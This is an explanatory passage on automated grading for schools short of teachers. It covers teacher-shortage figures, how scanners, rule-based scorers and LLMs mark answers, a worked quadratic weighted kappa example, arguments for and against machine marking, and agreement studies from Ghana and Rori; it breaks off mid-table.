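# Automated grading in under-resourced schools: teacher shortages, cost savings and the risks of replacing manual marking

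## Marking where teachers are scarce, and how machines grade

Automated grading means using software to mark pupils' answers, with or without written feedback. Exam boards have used the simplest version, scanners that read multiple-choice sheets, for decades. The newer version uses large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, which can follow written instructions such as a mark scheme. Companies now offer this software to schools with too few teachers, many of them in Africa, and say it will save teachers the hours they spend marking.

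### The size of the shortage

UNESCO's *The teachers we need for the education we want* (2023), a fact sheet from the United Nations' education agency, estimates that the world needs 44 million additional teachers by 2030 to give every child primary and secondary schooling. UNESCO's *Global Report on Teachers* (2024) made this the standard figure. In October 2026, UNESCO and its partners published a total of 50 million. Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026) reports that this consists of the same 44 million plus 6 million for pre-primary education. Because pre-primary classes produce little written work to mark, 44 million is still the relevant figure for a discussion of marking.

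The count of "additional" teachers needed includes replacements for people who leave. Free Press Journal's *UNESCO Warns Of Global Teacher Crisis* (2026) reports that replacements make up 58% of the demand worldwide, against a current workforce of 107 million. In sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, most of the demand is for new posts. UNESCO counted about 8.5 million primary and secondary teachers there in 2022 and estimated that the region would need 15.0 million recruits by 2030, or nearly 1.8 for every existing teacher. Only 5.6 million of those recruits would replace leavers, while the other 9.4 million would fill new posts for a growing school-age population. The region has also made the least progress among those with comparable figures. Its target fell by only 2 million, while the global target fell from 69 million in 2016 to 44 million.

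That split limits how far grading software can remedy the shortage. Even if lighter marking persuaded every African teacher who would otherwise leave to stay, which is impossible because the 5.6 million includes retirements and deaths, the region would still need to find, train and pay 9.4 million more. Software might plausibly help existing teachers do more, and the workload figures offer some support for this. *实现教育2030目标需新增5000万名教师* (穆灿灿, 2026), a China Education Daily article on UNESCO's October brief, gives an average of 19 hours a week in front of a class and about 60 hours of work in all. The remaining hours are unpaid and include marking, preparation and administration.

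Secondary schools need about 10.7 million of the 15 million recruits. Their pupils write longer answers and sit the exams that determine what happens to them next, so the shortage is greatest where marking is probably hardest to automate.

### Pupils per teacher

National pupil-teacher ratios may count all teachers or only trained ones, so they need to be compared with care. *Teachers Count* (2024), a fact sheet from the Teacher Task Force, a UNESCO-hosted alliance that works on teacher policy, counts pupils per trained teacher. On that measure, sub-Saharan primary schools averaged 60 in 2023, against 26 worldwide. Chad had 90, Sierra Leone 66, Rwanda 62 and Uganda 54. But only 64% of the region's primary teachers hold the minimum qualification, so the ratio of pupils to all teachers is roughly 38 (60 × 0.64), though the two averages may not cover the same countries. The NEU, a British teachers'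 union, gives the recommended ratio as around 40 to 1 in primary school and 25 to 1 in secondary.

Much of the African shortage is a shortage of *qualified* teachers. A grading machine may therefore help or displace someone who never trained to teach the subject, and comparing its marks with those of expert examiners may set a higher standard than the school meets today.

Averages also understate the problem in the worst-affected classrooms. According to KfW, the German development bank, Malawi's primary pupil-teacher ratio fell from 75 to 1 in 2015 to 65 to 1 in 2024, but the ratio is 40 to 1 in urban areas and 80 to 1 in remote ones. Rural classes of up to 200 pupils are not unusual. UNICEF's *Education Budget Brief* for Malawi reports that the average number of pupils per qualified teacher is close to the national target of 60 to 1, but that large classes remain common.

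The problem is different in South Africa, where many teachers are nearing retirement. allAfrica's *South Africa's Schools Are Losing Teachers Faster Than They Can Replace Them* (2026) reports 17,450 vacancies in 389,286 allocated teaching posts, a rate of about 4%. But almost half of publicly employed teachers are 50 or older, and they retire at 60.

A teacher's marking load depends on the number and size of their classes, which these ratios don't show. A secondary teacher who takes five classes of 50 for mathematics collects 250 exercise books. Techpoint Africa's *Notegrade.ai wants to be the all-in-one AI assistant for overworked teachers* cites a similar load from the founder of a grading start-up, who describes teachers giving individual feedback to about 250 students, with results often due a week after an exam. He is a former teaching assistant but is also selling the product, so his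 figure is best taken as an example of a heavy load, not an average one.

### Two marking jobs

Marking in these schools is really two jobs.

The class teacher, usually working alone, does the everyday marking of exercise books, homework, quizzes and end-of-term tests. Most of it is formative assessment, meaning marking that guides teaching and learning and has no lasting consequence for the pupil. A pupil who gets a wrong mark can complain about it the next day. The constraint is volume. If each pupil in a class of 80 writes one paragraph, marking them at two minutes each takes two hours and forty minutes. A teacher facing that every evening has an obvious reason to set less writing, or to tick pages without reading them closely.

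National exams are marked differently. An exam board, such as the Kenya National Examinations Council or the West African Examinations Council, collects the scripts (pupils' completed exam papers or answer booklets) and hires examiners, most of them serving teachers, for the marking season. The examiners first practise using a common mark scheme until they all apply it the same way. Senior examiners then re-mark samples of their work. Boards make these checks because high-stakes exam results decide certification, selection or school placement, and a pupil may have no second chance. Since most examiners are teachers, a country short of physics teachers is also short of physics examiners.

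For grading software, the main difference between national exams and classwork is how many pupils answer the same question. A national exam question may go to perhaps hundreds of thousands of pupils, so an exam board can have people mark a few thousand answers first and build a grading program from those. A teacher who writes a homework question on the blackboard might get 80 answers and has no marked examples to build from. Until recently, this ruled out automated grading in ordinary classrooms for anything beyond multiple choice and very short answers.

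### How a machine arrives at a mark

A two-mark science question might be "Why does a puddle disappear on a hot day?" The mark scheme gives one mark for saying that the water evaporates and one for saying that the sun's heat causes it.

The oldest method of machine grading uses multiple-choice questions. The pupil shades one bubble per question on a printed sheet. A scanner or phone camera aligns the image using black blocks printed along the sheet's edge, then measures how dark each bubble is. The program takes the bubble above a set threshold as the answer and compares it with the key. If two bubbles are dark, or none, it gives zero or passes the sheet to a person. Mistakes come from physical problems, such as faint pencil or a badly rubbed-out first choice. The main drawback is that the format limits what the exam can ask. Pupils don't explain their answers, and with four options a blind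 guess is right a quarter of the time.

To let pupils write a few words, somebody has to list the words that earn marks. A rule for the puddle question might award the first mark for "evaporat-", "vapour" or "turns to gas" and the second for "sun", "heat" or "hot". This works well for numbers, dates and one-word answers, but quickly becomes unreliable once pupils write sentences. "The sun did not evaporate it, it went in the soil" gets both marks because it contains "sun" and "evaporat-". "It dried up into the air" gets none, although many teachers would accept the idea. The rule-writer can add a fix for each such case, but the fixes accumulate. One attraction of this method is that anyone can inspect the rules. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, does not class it as AI, so long as human experts set the marking matrix and the program cannot adapt beyond it.

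Nobody can write such a list for an essay. Automated essay scoring, which the American psychologist Ellis Page began in the 1960s, gets around this by learning from marks that people have already given. In its classic form it goes like this:

1. Human markers score a few hundred essays or more on the same question.
2. A program measures features of each essay: its length, the rarity of its vocabulary, errors per hundred words, how far its wording overlaps with that of high-scoring essays.
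3. A statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the human marks, giving a formula such as: mark = a + b × (length) + c × (rare words) − d × (errors).
4. The program measures the same features in each new essay and applies the formula.

The formula does not assess the quality of the argument. It uses length and vocabulary as proxies for quality because the better writers in the training set tended to write more and use rarer words. Later systems replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks that find patterns in the text, but these still learn from human marks and reproduce the markers' habits. A new question also often requires a new batch of marked essays.

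An LLM removes that last requirement. The teacher or the software puts the question, the mark scheme and the pupil's answer into one set of instructions, perhaps with two or three marked examples, and asks for a mark and a reason. The model has learned from enough text to connect "it dried up into the air" with evaporation, so nobody has to list synonyms. A question written on the blackboard in the morning can be graded that night. However, the same answer can get a different mark on a second run, or after a small change to the instructions. The written reason is also generated text, and may not describe what produced the mark.

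### One answer, from page to mark

Pupils in most under-resourced schools write on paper, which adds several steps before grading starts. Suppose a girl answers the puddle question in pencil: "The sun heat the water and it become vapur and go up."

Her teacher photographs the page with a phone. The software straightens the image, evens out the shadow across it, finds the lines that belong to question 4, and reads the name or number at the top. A mistake at this stage can, for example, put a correct mark in another pupil's record.

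The software then has to read the handwriting. In one design, a handwriting recogniser turns the image into typed text and an LLM grades the text. In another, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, reads and grades the answer in one step. In both designs, her second mark depends on how the software reads "vapur". If it transcribes the word as written, or corrects it to "vapour", the grader has evidence for evaporation and she should get two marks. If it reads "paper", that evidence is lost, and even a grader that made no mistakes would give her one mark from the transcript. In a spelling test, silently correcting the word to "vapour" would give her a mark she hadn't earned.

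The two-stage design produces a transcript that the teacher can compare with the page to see whether a wrong mark came from the transcription or the grading. A single-pass system gives only the mark and the reason for it, unless someone has set it up to print a transcript too.

Finally, the software stores the mark and shows it to the teacher, perhaps with a comment for the pupil. How the teacher uses the mark is a separate design decision, arguably more important than the choice of model.

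### What job the machine has

When a machine is the sole marker, the pupil gets its mark without anyone looking at the answer. This saves the most labour, but no one checks for mistakes unless the pupil appeals.

As a second marker, the machine marks every answer independently of a human examiner. If the two marks are close, the board uses the human mark or an average. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, a senior examiner decides the mark. This saves work if the board previously had two people mark each script, because the machine can replace one of them. If only one person marked each script, the machine replaces no one, but it improves the quality of marking at extra cost.

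Software used as a checker runs after examiners have marked the scripts. It compares its own marks with theirs and flags any examiner who has become harsher in the afternoon, or any script whose mark seems out of line. A person then re-marks the flagged work, and the software's mark never counts towards the result.

A sorter marks every answer first and attaches a measure of confidence to each mark. The board keeps the high-confidence marks and sends the other answers to people. This is the most tempting arrangement for a system short of examiners, since a machine that keeps 70% of the answers removes 70% of the first marking. But the saving is safe only if the machine's confidence tracks its accuracy, and the machine can give an unusual answer a wrong mark with high confidence. The sorter is also the sole marker for the 70% of answers that no person sees.

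Regulators treat these jobs differently. Ofqual (2026) describes AI as promising for quality assurance, which is roughly the checker's job, and for training markers, but as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Its regulations do not permit AI as the sole mechanism for awarding marks, partly as a matter of definition. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from an English awarding body, quotes the regulator's description of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". On a plain reading, that also covers the answers a sorter marks without passing them to a person.

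Classroom tools tend to blur the categories. *AI in Education* (Oladipupo, 2026), an essay for the Nigerian non-profit LEAP Africa, recommends that software draft comments against a rubric and that the teacher then verify and "humanise" them. This is human review, in which a person checks some or all of the machine's output and can change it. How much of the marking the teacher really does depends on how carefully she reads the comments, including late at night when she has already read dozens. If she approves every comment without checking it, the software is in effect the only marker.

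In e-marking, human examiners mark scanned scripts on a screen. The software shares out the scripts, adds up the marks and can insert pre-marked answers to test whether an examiner is keeping to the standard, but a person decides every mark. E-marking is easy to confuse with automated grading in news stories, where a board that announces "digital marking" may only have bought scanners. A board that uses e-marking already has an image of every script, which makes a later move to automated grading much easier.

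### Validity and reliability

Two terms from testing theory come up in debates about how well machines mark. Reliability is the degree to which the same work would get the same mark again, from another marker or from the same marker at another time. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports how people use a score.

A program that awarded one mark per ten words would be perfectly reliable, but its marks would have almost no validity. Very unreliable marks also can't be valid for much, because a large part of each mark is luck. A tool can be judged valid only for a particular use. Rough marks may be good enough to show a teacher that half the class has missed evaporation, but nowhere near good enough to decide who gets a secondary school place.

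Justifying machine marking in high-stakes exams takes more than showing that the machine's marks match human ones. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper, covers several published frameworks for making this case, including best practice from the American testing organisation ETS and guidelines from two international testing bodies. It also includes a worked case for feature-based essay scoring. Most studies of automated grading report only agreement, meaning how closely the machine's marks match human marks for the same work. Agreement is useful evidence, but it is measured against human marks, and human markers disagree with each other. A machine can closely match a careless examiner and still be wrong.

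### Measuring agreement, with ten answers

The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which the two marks are identical. It is easy to understand and can be badly misleading. Researchers therefore often report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance and penalises large differences more than small ones. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance. The formula is

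QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that got mark i from the human and mark j from the machine. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the machine's marks were shuffled at random among the answers. It equals the number of answers the human gave mark i, times the number the machine gave mark j, divided by the total number of answers. The weight wᵢⱼ is (i − j)² / (k − 1)², where k is the number of possible marks. With marks of 0, 1 and 2, a match has weight 0, a difference of one mark has weight 0.25, and a difference of two has weight 1.

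Suppose ten pupils answer the puddle question, which is easy. The teacher gives eight of them 2, one 1 and one 0. The machine's marks match the teacher's for nine pupils, but it gives full marks to the pupil who got 0 from the teacher.

| | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Teacher's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher: 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher: 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
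| Machine's total | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Raw agreement is 90%. For QWK, the top of the fraction is easy: one answer is two marks out, so the sum is 1 × 1 = 1. The bottom needs the expected count for each kind of mismatch, times its weight:

- teacher 0, machine 2: (1 × 9 / 10) × 1 = 0.9
- teacher 0, machine 1: (1 × 1 / 10) × 0.25 = 0.025
- teacher 1, machine 2: (1 × 9 / 10) × 0.25 = 0.225
- teacher 2, machine 1: (8 × 1 / 10) × 0.25 = 0.2

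The machine never gave a 0, so the other mismatches add nothing to the total, which is 1.35. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/1.35, or about 0.26.

The same ten answers give 90% raw agreement but a QWK of only 0.26, partly because nearly everyone got full marks, so almost any generous marker would have matched the teacher most of the time. Giving every pupil 2 without reading the answers would produce 80% raw agreement and a QWK of exactly 0. The QWK is also low because the machine gave full marks to the one pupil who hadn't understood at all, whom a teacher would most need to identify. If it had given that pupil 1 instead of 2, raw agreement would still be 90%, but QWK would rise to about 0.83.

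Ten answers are too few to judge a real system, since a single answer can change the result this much. QWK can also be high when a machine is often wrong. If essays are marked out of 20 and the human marks vary widely, with a standard deviation of 4, a machine that was one mark out on every essay, too high as often as too low, would have a raw agreement of zero but a QWK of about 0.97. With a pass mark of 10, about half of the pupils who deserved exactly 10 would fail.

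## The arguments for and against, and what each depends on

How accurate a mark needs to be depends on what people hope to get from it. Supporters of automated grading hope it will improve learning. Their argument is a chain of four claims, each of which depends on an assumption.

1. Software takes over routine marking. This assumes that marking has a routine part that separates cleanly from the rest, and that the software does that part well enough on the work these schools produce.
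2. Teachers gain time. This assumes that photographing pages, checking marks and dealing with complaints takes less time than marking did.
3. Pupils get more feedback, sooner. This assumes that someone sets the extra writing, or that the software marks work nobody marked before, and that pupils read what comes back.
4. Pupils learn more. This assumes that the feedback is right and that pupils do something differently because of it.

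The second and third claims partly compete. In the class of 80, marking each paragraph by hand takes two minutes. If photographing and checking a page takes one minute, software saves 80 minutes for a teacher who had been marking every paragraph. If she had given up marking paragraphs, it adds 80 minutes to her work, but her pupils get feedback they never had before. Either result may be worthwhile, but a company can't promise both for the same paragraphs.

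The argument can also fail for less obvious reasons. Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, listed several before running a trial of essay-marking software in Brazil. Practice essays on the software could replace, one for one, the essays that teachers would have set anyway. Slow computers could mean that pupils wrote fewer essays in total. Teachers might distrust the software and go on marking everything. Or they might use the time saved to work fewer unpaid hours at home, which would benefit them but would not support the third claim.

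How much time a teacher saves also depends on whether pupils trust the software's feedback. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers report that pupils questioned the feedback and expected the teacher to confirm or correct it. One engineering teacher compares the software to a new teaching assistant whose first pass is fast and helpful, but adds, "I still review and make final grading decisions."

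### Routine and nonroutine work

The first claim borrows an idea from labour economics. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. A task is nonroutine if people can do it but can't spell out the rules well enough for a programmer. Their theory has three assumptions: computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in nonroutine ones, neither kind of task fully substitutes for the other, and more routine work makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive. In symbols,

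Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computing power, N is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because C is added to R, computers directly replace routine labour. Because the total then multiplies N, cheaper computing raises the value of what people still do. In a classroom, R might be ticking and adding up, and N might be explaining. If software tells a teacher that 30 of her 80 pupils think the puddle only soaked into the soil, her next ten minutes of explanation should do more good.

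Autor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a machine must do everything the worker did. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's job without being able to verify a signature. Ferman, Lima and Riva apply the same reasoning to schools, drawing on later work by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Software that checks spelling and sentence structure can be useful even if it doesn't understand the text, provided the teacher then spends her time discussing arguments with pupils.

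The argument is good but dated. It separated routine from nonroutine tasks by whether someone could write down the rules, and large language models don't need anyone to do that. The 2003 paper gives reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as an example of a nonroutine task, and vision-language models now read handwriting. As late as 2020, Ferman and colleagues called it speculative whether AI would ever interpret written content. So the theory no longer predicts that machines will take over only the dull part of marking, and a school that wants teachers to judge students' arguments now has to choose to reserve that work for them.

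Which part of the work is automated also affects who gets hired. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on workers depends on whether the remaining tasks need more or less expertise. If software removes the simple tasks, the remaining job is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and those who do earn more. If it removes the hardest tasks, more people can do the remaining work and wages tend to fall, as Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement*.

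That second path lends some support to the fear that cheap marking will give governments an excuse not to hire. A finance ministry could decide that a classroom needs only software and an adult to keep order, especially in a region where more than a third of primary teachers already lack the minimum qualification. This is a forecast about politics, and the best evidence on it would be hiring records from before and after a government bought the software. An obvious objection is that governments have left millions of posts unfilled without any such excuse, though a ministry that wants to save on salaries may still find one useful.

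### The Human Readers petition

The best-known statement of the case against automated grading is the "Human Reader" petition, which people in higher education launched in 2013 (Education Week, 2013). Two groups of American states were then designing new school tests and considering machine scoring for the essays. In a reprinted version of the petition, Professionals Against Machine Scoring of Student Essays (2014) assert that computers cannot read and therefore cannot measure qualities such as reasoning, adequacy of evidence and veracity. They accuse scoring engines of rating surface features such as word size and essay length. The petitioners wanted machine scores excluded from every decision affecting a person's life or livelihood, even where a human also marks the essay. They also asked schools to stop buying the software and teachers to stop using its data in lessons.

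Much of this criticism was fair to the scoring engines of the time. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman describes a program he built to show that incoherent essays could score highly if they contained the right proxies for good writing. It is harder to dismiss LLMs on these grounds.

But the deeper objection remains that a machine's mark can match a human's and still rest on the wrong evidence. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three leading models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The models gave more credit for linguistic features of the writing than the human markers did. Such a model will agree quite well with human markers in a group where the fluent writers also tend to know the most, but it will give too low a mark to a pupil who understands evaporation and writes "it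 become vapur and go up". Such pupils are common in schools that teach and examine in a second language.

Human markers also reward the wrong things. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* points out that a marker who is impressed by something the mark scheme doesn't ask for, or who shares the pupil's beliefs, may overlook what is missing from the answer. This is true, but it shows only that both human and automated marking need to be tested for this problem.

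Ferman and colleagues answer the petition differently. They argue that software should be judged by whether pupils do better once schools use it, not by whether it perfectly imitates a teacher's marking. Their own trial found higher essay scores.

This reply is persuasive for classroom marking, where the mark is only a means to learning. It doesn't apply to a final exam, where the mark is the purpose and the pupil has usually left before any feedback could help. Pupils in the trial practised with the software, but human graders marked Brazil's national exam, with two graders for each essay and a third if the first two disagreed by too much. The reply therefore makes the petitioners' demand that teachers stop using machine feedback in lessons look much weaker, but it doesn't address their demand about high-stakes exams.

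### What teachers learn by marking

Tamara Tate, who studies writing instruction at the University of California, Irvine, told The Hechinger Report in 2024 that teaching could suffer if teachers delegate too much grading, because seeing pupils' common mistakes helps them decide what to teach next. For example, a teacher who never sees the papers may not notice that her pupils need a lesson on run-on sentences. This concern applies even to classroom grading, which most people consider safe.

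Direct evidence for this is thin. The nearest research is Coleman and Johnson (2026), *How does examining influence teachers' assessment literacy?*, which surveyed 103 teachers who mark public exams, mostly in the UK, about what had shaped their ability to use assessment well. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated examining 4.73 on average, against 3.49 for teaching and 2.51 for their initial training. The differences are large, but the respondents had chosen both to be examiners and to answer the survey, and the researchers work for an exam board that relies on examiners.

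Goldberg (2012), in *Judgment-Based Scoring by Teachers as Professional Development*, reviewed American experience and was much more sceptical. Support for the idea was mostly anecdotal, and states had rarely checked whether marking changed teaching. In Maryland, teachers liked scoring the state's tests but often struggled to apply the experience in their own classrooms. Officials in Washington State had valued scoring as training, but the state dropped teachers from it in 2009 to save money. This suggests that a training benefit may be sacrificed when budgets are tight if nobody has measured it.

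Even if teachers learn by marking, they may not need to mark everything. Teacher magazine's *Marking exams is good PD, but not all teachers can access it* describes a workshop in which trainee teachers marked real pupils' writing, knowing the scores would never reach the pupils. The likely benefits came from discussing the work with colleagues and seeing how varied it was, both of which are possible with a handful of scripts.

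Suppose a teacher lets software mark all 80 paragraphs but reads 15 of them herself, chosen at random. If 16 pupils have made the same mistake, she has about a 98% chance of seeing it at least once, and on average she will see it three times. If only four have made it, her chance falls to 57%. Half an hour of reading would therefore preserve most of what she learns about the class as a whole, but much less of what she learns about individual pupils, since she would not read the work of 65 of them that day. She would also have to do the reading, and she has little reason to if the tool was sold on the promise of no more marking.

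### Writing for the expected reader

Pupils adjust their work to whoever will read it. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) cites earlier research in which some students wrongly believed that an AI grader only looked for keywords. A pupil who believes that has good reason to answer the puddle question with just "sun heat evaporation", even if the software would have understood a full sentence. NCTE, the American association of English teachers, argued that machine scoring also changes what adults ask for, because computers scored long pieces less well, which gave test makers a reason to set short ones.

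Some critics see automated grading as disrespectful to pupils. *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, which concerns the Massachusetts state tests, objects that schools forbid pupils to hand in essays written by ChatGPT while the state has a model grade pupils' essays and has people look at only 10% of them. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center, at the University of Colorado, responds to the complaint that Perelman's nonsense essays were bad-faith writing by calling machine scoring bad-faith assessment.

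These objections are strongest for essays, which are meant to persuade a reader, and much weaker for two-mark science questions. In classes where the teacher no longer has time to read written work, pupils' essays may already go unread.

### From answer to decision

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, developed an account of validity that helps to sort out these arguments. According to *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), it has become the dominant approach for automated scoring. Kane treats the use of a test score as an argument that runs from the pupil's answer to a decision about the pupil, and asks for evidence at every step. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the framework, names the four steps as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. The evidence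 they call for differs sharply between homework and a school-leaving exam:

| Step | Homework, to plan the next lesson | School-leaving exam, to award a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the answer to a mark | The marks pick out most of the pupils who missed the idea | Marks follow the mark scheme for every group of pupils, including those with poor handwriting or weak English |
| Generalisation: from this mark to the marks the pupil would get on similar questions | Hardly matters, since the teacher will ask again next week | A different set of questions, or a second run of the software, would give nearly the same result |
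| Extrapolation: from test performance to ability outside the test | The pupil can use the idea in the next topic | Pupils with higher marks do better in later study or work |
| Implications: from ability to a decision | Reteaching helps, and costs little if it was unnecessary | The pass mark is in the right place, and pupils can appeal against mistakes |

The agreement figures in most studies support only the first row. A common standard is that a machine should agree with a human at least as closely as two humans agree with each other. A machine could meet this standard and still give marks that are poor predictors of how a pupil will cope at college.

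Generalisation is also harder for a machine than it looks, because one machine applies the same biases to the whole exam. Suppose a pupil answers ten questions and the typical marking error on each is one mark. If ten examiners mark one question each and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is about 3.2 marks (the square root of 10). If one marker makes the same one-mark error on all ten, the total is wrong by 10 marks. Using several models doesn't necessarily solve this. Corsi and colleagues found that their three models all tended to overmark weak work and undermark strong work, so combining the models did not remove the tendency.

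### Compared with what?

The alternative to grading software is often worse than a good teacher with time to read, which is the comparison both sides tend to make. The Hechinger Report calculates that an English teacher with six classes of 25 would need 50 hours to mark one set of essays at 20 minutes each. Tate, describing the models of 2024, judged ChatGPT to be "certainly as good as an overburdened below-average teacher", but ruled it out for high-stakes tests and final grades. Her comparison is the relevant one for a teacher with 250 exercise books to mark.

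The speed of feedback also matters. In the version of the Brazilian software that used human graders, pupils waited three working days on average for their final mark. According to Ferman and colleagues, the company knew that a significant share of pupils never came back to look at it. Pupils may therefore benefit more from a cruder comment that appears while they are still at the keyboard than from a careful one they never read.

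Wrong feedback can be worse than none, even in schools where the alternative to automated grading is no marking at all. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made an automatic grader err. Accepting wrong answers harmed learning, because students were less likely to suspect a mistake in an answer marked correct. A pupil whose wrong answer is ticked will probably be less inclined to question it than one whose answer is unmarked. For practice work, software that is slightly too strict may therefore be safer than software that is slightly too generous, as long as pupils can challenge its marks.

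Schools short of staff to mark work also have options besides software. A teacher can read a sample of the work and discuss it with the whole class, or have pupils mark each other's work from answers on the board. A trial that compares software only with no marking at all will overstate the benefit of choosing software.

Automated grading has to meet a much higher standard in a national exam, because the alternative is a trained examiner, with a senior examiner checking a sample of their work. If a country can't find enough physics examiners, the alternative might be late results or examiners from another subject, but an exam board should be able to show that before using it as an argument.

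### Marking errors at the pass mark

In an exam with a pass mark, small marking errors matter most for pupils close to it. Suppose the marks pupils deserve have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and the pass mark is 40. Suppose also that the marking is right on average, but each script's mark includes a random error with a standard deviation of 5. If both the deserved marks and the errors are normally distributed, about 8 in every 100 pupils will wrongly pass or fail.

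Now let the marker also be consistently harsh or generous by 3 marks. Per 1,000 pupils, the results are roughly:

| | Deserve to pass but fail | Deserve to fail but pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 47 | 36 |
| Random error, 3 marks too harsh | 92 | 16 |
| Random error, 3 marks too generous | 20 | 67 |

Marking that is 3 marks in 100 too harsh nearly doubles the number of pupils who fail unfairly, adding about 4,500 in an exam with 100,000 candidates. If the bias is constant, though, the board can easily correct it by having people re-mark a random sample of scripts, measuring the average difference and adjusting everyone's marks.

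The pattern that Corsi and colleagues found is harder to correct because it raises some pupils' marks and lowers others'. Suppose a machine made no random errors but pulled every mark a fifth of the way towards the average of 50. A pupil who deserves 38 would get 40.4 and pass. A scholarship that requires 70 would go only to pupils who deserve at least 75, which would cut the number of winners from about 91 per 1,000 to 48. The average mark would stay the same, so a board that checked only the average would miss the problem.

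The same arithmetic applies to human markers. Two people who each had a random error of 5 marks in this exam would produce marks with a correlation of 0.90. Corsi and colleagues cite studies of British university marking in which correlations between human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, so an error of 5 marks is close to the best result in those studies. At a correlation of 0.7, the random error would be nearly 10 marks, and about 15 pupils in 100 would be on the wrong side of the line.

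With either kind of marker, a board gains most by assigning its scarce examiners to scripts near the pass mark. In the example with random error only, about a fifth of scripts score within 5 marks of the pass mark, and these include about four-fifths of the scripts wrongly passed or failed.

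## How closely machine marks match human marks on typed answers and essays

Most claims about accuracy rest on agreement studies, in which people mark a set of answers and software marks the same answers without access to the human marks. The better studies also have two people mark the same work independently, to show how much human markers normally disagree.

The choice of human mark used for comparison can make a machine look better than it is. Some researchers use a single marker's score, and others use a mark that several people settled together. The settled mark is fairer but also easier to match, because it is mostly free of individual mistakes. Suppose two markers' scores each correlate at 0.90 with the settled marks, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their scores will then correlate with each other at only 0.81 (0.90 × 0.90). Software that correlates with the settled marks at 0.85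 therefore agrees with them better than the two markers agree with each other, but it is still a worse marker than either person, since each of them correlates with the settled marks at 0.90.

### Short answers from African pupils

Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on pupils' answers from Ghana. Of the 162 pupils assessed, 32 could not yet read well enough to take the main test. The other 130 read a 400-word story from an international test for fourth graders and wrote answers to six questions. Their average age was 13, and only about one in eight spoke English at home. Some also answered questions aloud about a second story, for a total of 1,068 answers.

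Two raters each marked every answer twice, once as right or wrong and once on three levels that allowed partial credit. The lead author also marked every answer, to break ties. The raters had instructions to overlook small spelling and grammar errors, and they marked generously. One pupil, asked why the animals in the story were trying to climb to the treetops, wrote "the flooded tives was splashing around the", and all three markers gave full credit.

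GPT-4 received the passage, the question, the answer, a short instruction and a few examples. When answers were marked on three levels, its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.92, against 0.91 for the human raters. When they were marked only right or wrong, its chance-corrected agreement was 0.89, against 0.96 for the humans. The three-level result supports the claim of near-parity with experts, but the right-or-wrong result is more informative. Because people hardly ever disagreed about whether an answer was right, most of GPT-4's shortfall there was probably real error.

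GPT-4 was also poor at recognising answers that deserved partial credit. When it marked an answer partially correct, the settled human mark was the same only 39% of the time. These errors have little effect on QWK, which penalises near misses only lightly.

On the right-or-wrong task, it accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected about 8% of right ones. Rejecting right answers is probably the safer error for practice work. But most of the questions asked pupils to find something stated outright in the story, so the result is weak evidence of how well it marks questions that require inference.

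Mathematics answers can be hard to mark by machine even with an answer key, because pupils typing on a phone can write a correct answer in many ways. *Learning to Love LLMs for Answer Interpretation* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a data set called AMMORE to study this problem. It holds about 53,000 answers that 2,508 people sent to Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in early 2024. Most of these people lived in Nigeria, Ghana or South Africa. Rising Academies, a school network based in Ghana, runs Rori and also helped with the reading study. Four of the paper's eight authors have ties to the network.

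Rori already marked answers with a set of rules. Two mathematics educators reviewed the answers that the rules had classed as wrong or as non-answers, and found 1,186 that were correct. For example, the key for 1/5 × 2/3 = _/15 was 2, and the rules rejected a pupil's answer of "2/15". The paper puts such cases at about 1% of the data, though 1,186 out of 53,000 is closer to 2%. It also reports that the rules never accepted a wrong answer, but the check it describes could not have found one because it covered only rejected answers.

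Rules can check simple answers, such as whether "12" matches "12", so it is more practical to send an LLM only the answers that rules can't settle. Rules take about 0.006 seconds per answer and give the same result every time. The most accurate LLM method took 2.8 seconds on average and sometimes 16, and each call costs money.

The paper's abstract describes the LLM as grading just the 1% that the rules got wrong. The actual test was broader. The team removed duplicates and trivial cases, such as exact matches with the key, and kept 4,463 answers that needed some interpretation, about a third of them correct. They then compared six methods:

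| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the key | 79% | 0.44 | 61% |
| Rules that tidy up the text before matching | 96% | 0.90 | 7% |
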